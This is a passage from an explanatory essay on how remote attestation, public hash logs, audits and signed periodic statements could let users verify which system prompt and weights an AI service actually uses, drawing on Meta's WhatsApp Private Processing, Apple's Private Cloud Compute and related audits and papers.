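With attestation, a chip signs the statement instead of the company. The chip runs the software in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of the machine that even the administrators shouldn't be able to read or alter. The following steps are a simplified version of the design in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper, last revised in October 2026, on AI features such as message summaries:

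1. When the protected environment starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software in it, called the *measurement*.
2. That software loads the system prompt and confirms that the prompt's hash is in the public log.
3. The user's device asks for a connection and sends a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that covers the measurement, the evidence about the prompt, the random number and the key for this connection.
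5. The device checks the report, and sends the user's message only if every check succeeds.

Each check protects against a different kind of cheating.

| What the device checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer | An ordinary computer producing a fake report |
| The random number is the one the device sent | Someone replaying a real report from an earlier session |
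| The key in the report matches the connection | Another machine presenting this machine's report |
| The software and prompt are in the log | The company using a version it never logged |
| Neither is on a list of withdrawn versions | An old version coming back into use |

The check for withdrawn versions could help with a fault like xAI's in July 2025, when an update restored instructions the company had meant to retire. For the check to work, xAI would have had to log those instructions separately and mark them as withdrawn. Some system other than a user's phone would also have had to run the check, because the bot replied in public on X.

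Attestation covers only what the developer chooses to include. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to prove that an AI agent's replies passed through a particular public safety filter. A public program f takes the user's message x and the developer's secret s and produces the reply r = f(x, s). The signed report covers f, x and r. The agent's system prompt is part of s, which the developer loads after the chip has measured the program. A user can therefore confirm that the filter ran without learning anything about the prompt. To prove which prompt was in use, the developer would have to make the prompt part of f or add its hash to the report.

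Their agent also sent its requests to GPT-5.1 through an outside API, so the attestation couldn't cover any text the API provider added, such as the hidden prompt Willison found in GPT-5's API.

Even a carefully designed system can leave files out of the chip's measurement by mistake. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's system by the security firm Trail of Bits before launch. The system read some configuration files after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used them to load different code, and the attestation would still have passed. A system prompt in an unmeasured file would have the same weakness. The auditors reported 28 problems, eight of them severe. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and did not fix the other eight, which were minor.

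### Whom the user still has to trust

A valid report identifies the software, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that this doesn't show the software is harmless. Somebody has to read the source code to make sure it doesn't add a sentence after checking the logged prompt, and confirm that the code produces the program the chip measured. The usual way to confirm this is a *reproducible build*, which gives everyone who compiles the same code an identical file. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for their systems.

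Users also depend on the chip's manufacturer, the people who guard the machines against physical tampering, and whoever wrote the app that checks the report. Larch would probably write that app itself. It would have even more control on a website, because the site sends the checking code to the browser along with the page.

### What Apple and Meta prove today

Apple keeps the best-known public log of AI server software. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes a server system, introduced in 2024, for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records measurements of all the code on these servers in an append-only log. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software is in the log can read it. Apple also promised to release the software for inspection within 90 days of logging it.

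In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation of the most sensitive components there relies on at least two independent vendors. This makes users less dependent on any one chip maker.

Apple's system shows that a company can log its server software publicly and have consumer devices enforce the log. But Apple's list of what it publishes includes code and software images, not system prompts. The log would cover instructions inside a software image, but the user's device assembles the request, including the prompt, so some instructions may come from the device instead.

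Meta comes closer to proving which prompt it serves. It sends hashes of its system prompts to a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. As part of the attestation, WhatsApp checks evidence of those log entries, which lets it confirm that the server loaded a prompt Meta had logged. But users and outside researchers cannot read that prompt, because Meta treats prompts and model weights as private.

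WhatsApp users who turn on transparency reports can also export a record of their requests and the replies, along with the attestation and Cloudflare's dated signatures.

Meta describes Cloudflare's log as a simple one without the tree of hashes, so users rely heavily on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review that Meta commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) note that Cloudflare has contractual obligations to Meta but not to WhatsApp's users. They think the risk to Cloudflare's reputation protects users instead.

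Google has not gone as far with Private AI Compute, its own protected service. Google says an external auditor validated the design of the first release and that the company plans to add further attestation and transparency.

No major developer appears to both publish a system prompt and prove that it is the one in use. Anthropic publishes its prompts without such proof, while Meta can prove that the prompt in use matches a text, but outsiders can't read that text. If one company did both, users could check the prompt in their own conversations against the public one. The necessary components already exist, at least for services that run on protected hardware.

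### Prompts that vary and change

Most chat prompts vary with the user's settings. Larch could log each block of text and the program that joins the blocks, instead of logging every combination, and each receipt could list the blocks used. Six optional features would then require six entries instead of 64. The summary prompts that Bakos Lang and colleagues examined are even simpler, because each is a template with one blank for the user's messages.

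Larch could put the Fenwick sentence in a blank meant for the user's saved preferences, so the app should let users see what went into each blank. Personal text doesn't belong in a public log, even as a plain hash, because people could guess short facts about someone and check each guess against the hash. The user's own receipt could contain a commitment to the text instead.

Privacy protections can also make it harder to serve one person a special prompt. Meta routes requests through a relay run by another company, Fastly, so that Meta can't send a chosen user to a chosen machine. A company with this setup would struggle to single out a suspected tester, and the special prompt would need its own log entry. A chat service that requires people to log in would have more trouble offering this protection.

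Logging need not slow down urgent edits, because calculating and recording a hash takes very little time. Meta releases a new version of its basic server software every week and sets each version to expire after some weeks, while models last for months. The list of trending topics also has its own section of the log.

The same method can reveal changes in the weights. A public log would have shown a different hash for each of the five major GPT-4o updates that OpenAI released under one name. But a new hash shows only that the weights changed, and even a tiny, harmless change produces one.

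*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by testing the model inside the protected environment. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the auditor supplies encrypted test questions, so neither sees what the other supplied. The chip signs a report linking the score to the hashes of the weights and the test. Later, when a user talks to the model, a new report links the reply to the same weights and score. The design doesn't prove which system prompt the developer used, but it could if the report also included the prompt's hash.

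### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on similar processors without protection, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Much of the gap was because the protected environment couldn't use graphics chips. The researchers expect that a version using them could reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. Meta already runs its models on graphics chips with this kind of protection.

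Protecting only the software around the model adds a smaller delay. In tests by Jin and colleagues, replies and filtering took about a third longer on average, and producing the signed report added a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but this was only an increase from about one cent an hour to about 19 cents.

Encryption can in principle protect the computation without special hardware. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that generates about 0.2 tokens per second this way, so a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes.

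Automatic publication, signed hashes and outside copies need none of this hardware, so cost is a poor excuse for not adopting them. They would help when a company forgets to update the published prompt or rewrites it later. Protecting users from a company that is willing to lie about what its servers run is more expensive.

### Checking text that stays confidential

Some developers will keep parts of their prompts secret. The AI Futures Project would allow this for dangerous information if outside experts checked the hidden passages. An auditor with confidential access could check them, and a logged commitment would tie the auditor's findings to one exact text.

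Larch would first log a commitment to the hidden text. It would then give the auditor the text and the random number to check against the log. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which a company opens a public commitment for a regulator. After reading the text, the auditor could publish a signed statement that the prompt with this commitment doesn't favour any insurer. Attestation would let users' devices confirm that the servers were using that prompt. If Larch changed a word, it would need a new commitment, and the auditor's statement would no longer apply.

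NCC Group has done part of this for WhatsApp. Bakos Lang and colleagues read Meta's unpublished prompts for summarising long and short conversations and for checking the results, and judged them all fit for their tasks. But that judgment covers only the prompts as they were when reviewed in the first half of 2025. The whole assessment took 115 person-days, presumably spent mostly on code and hardware, which is too much to repeat after every edit.

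Auditors could reduce their work by reading only the changes to the prompt. A program in the protected environment could also search each new prompt for insurers' names, unfamiliar websites or instructions to conceal something, and the chip could sign the result without revealing the text. The program would miss a carefully worded instruction, so someone would still have to read the prompt from time to time.

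### Why silence needs a deadline

When a public archive stops changing, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt has stayed the same or the company has stopped updating the archive. xAI's repository had this problem after its last known update in December 2025. A company can fix this by signing a statement at regular intervals, even when nothing has changed. Larch could sign a daily list of the hashes of every prompt it had used since the previous statement, and outsiders could then notice a missing statement within a day. Larch could still sign a false statement, but it would be telling an explicit lie under a signature it couldn't easily disown.

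In Meta's system, the app enforces a version of this. Every three hours, Meta publishes its list of withdrawn software and prompts, and each signature on the list expires after 24 hours. WhatsApp won't accept a server without a valid list. If Meta stopped publishing the list, the service would stop working within about a day, and people would notice.

Grokipedia had no such deadline. It stopped deciding on suggested edits around 24 April 2026, and xAI did not announce the change. The submission form kept working, so people kept sending corrections that nobody reviewed. Some contributors complained over the following weeks, but each could see only a small part of the site. To establish that the halt was general, DiResta and Robertson sampled 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles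 from before and after the halt, and none of the text had changed. They published their findings on 5 August. A daily signed count of decisions would have revealed the halt in April.
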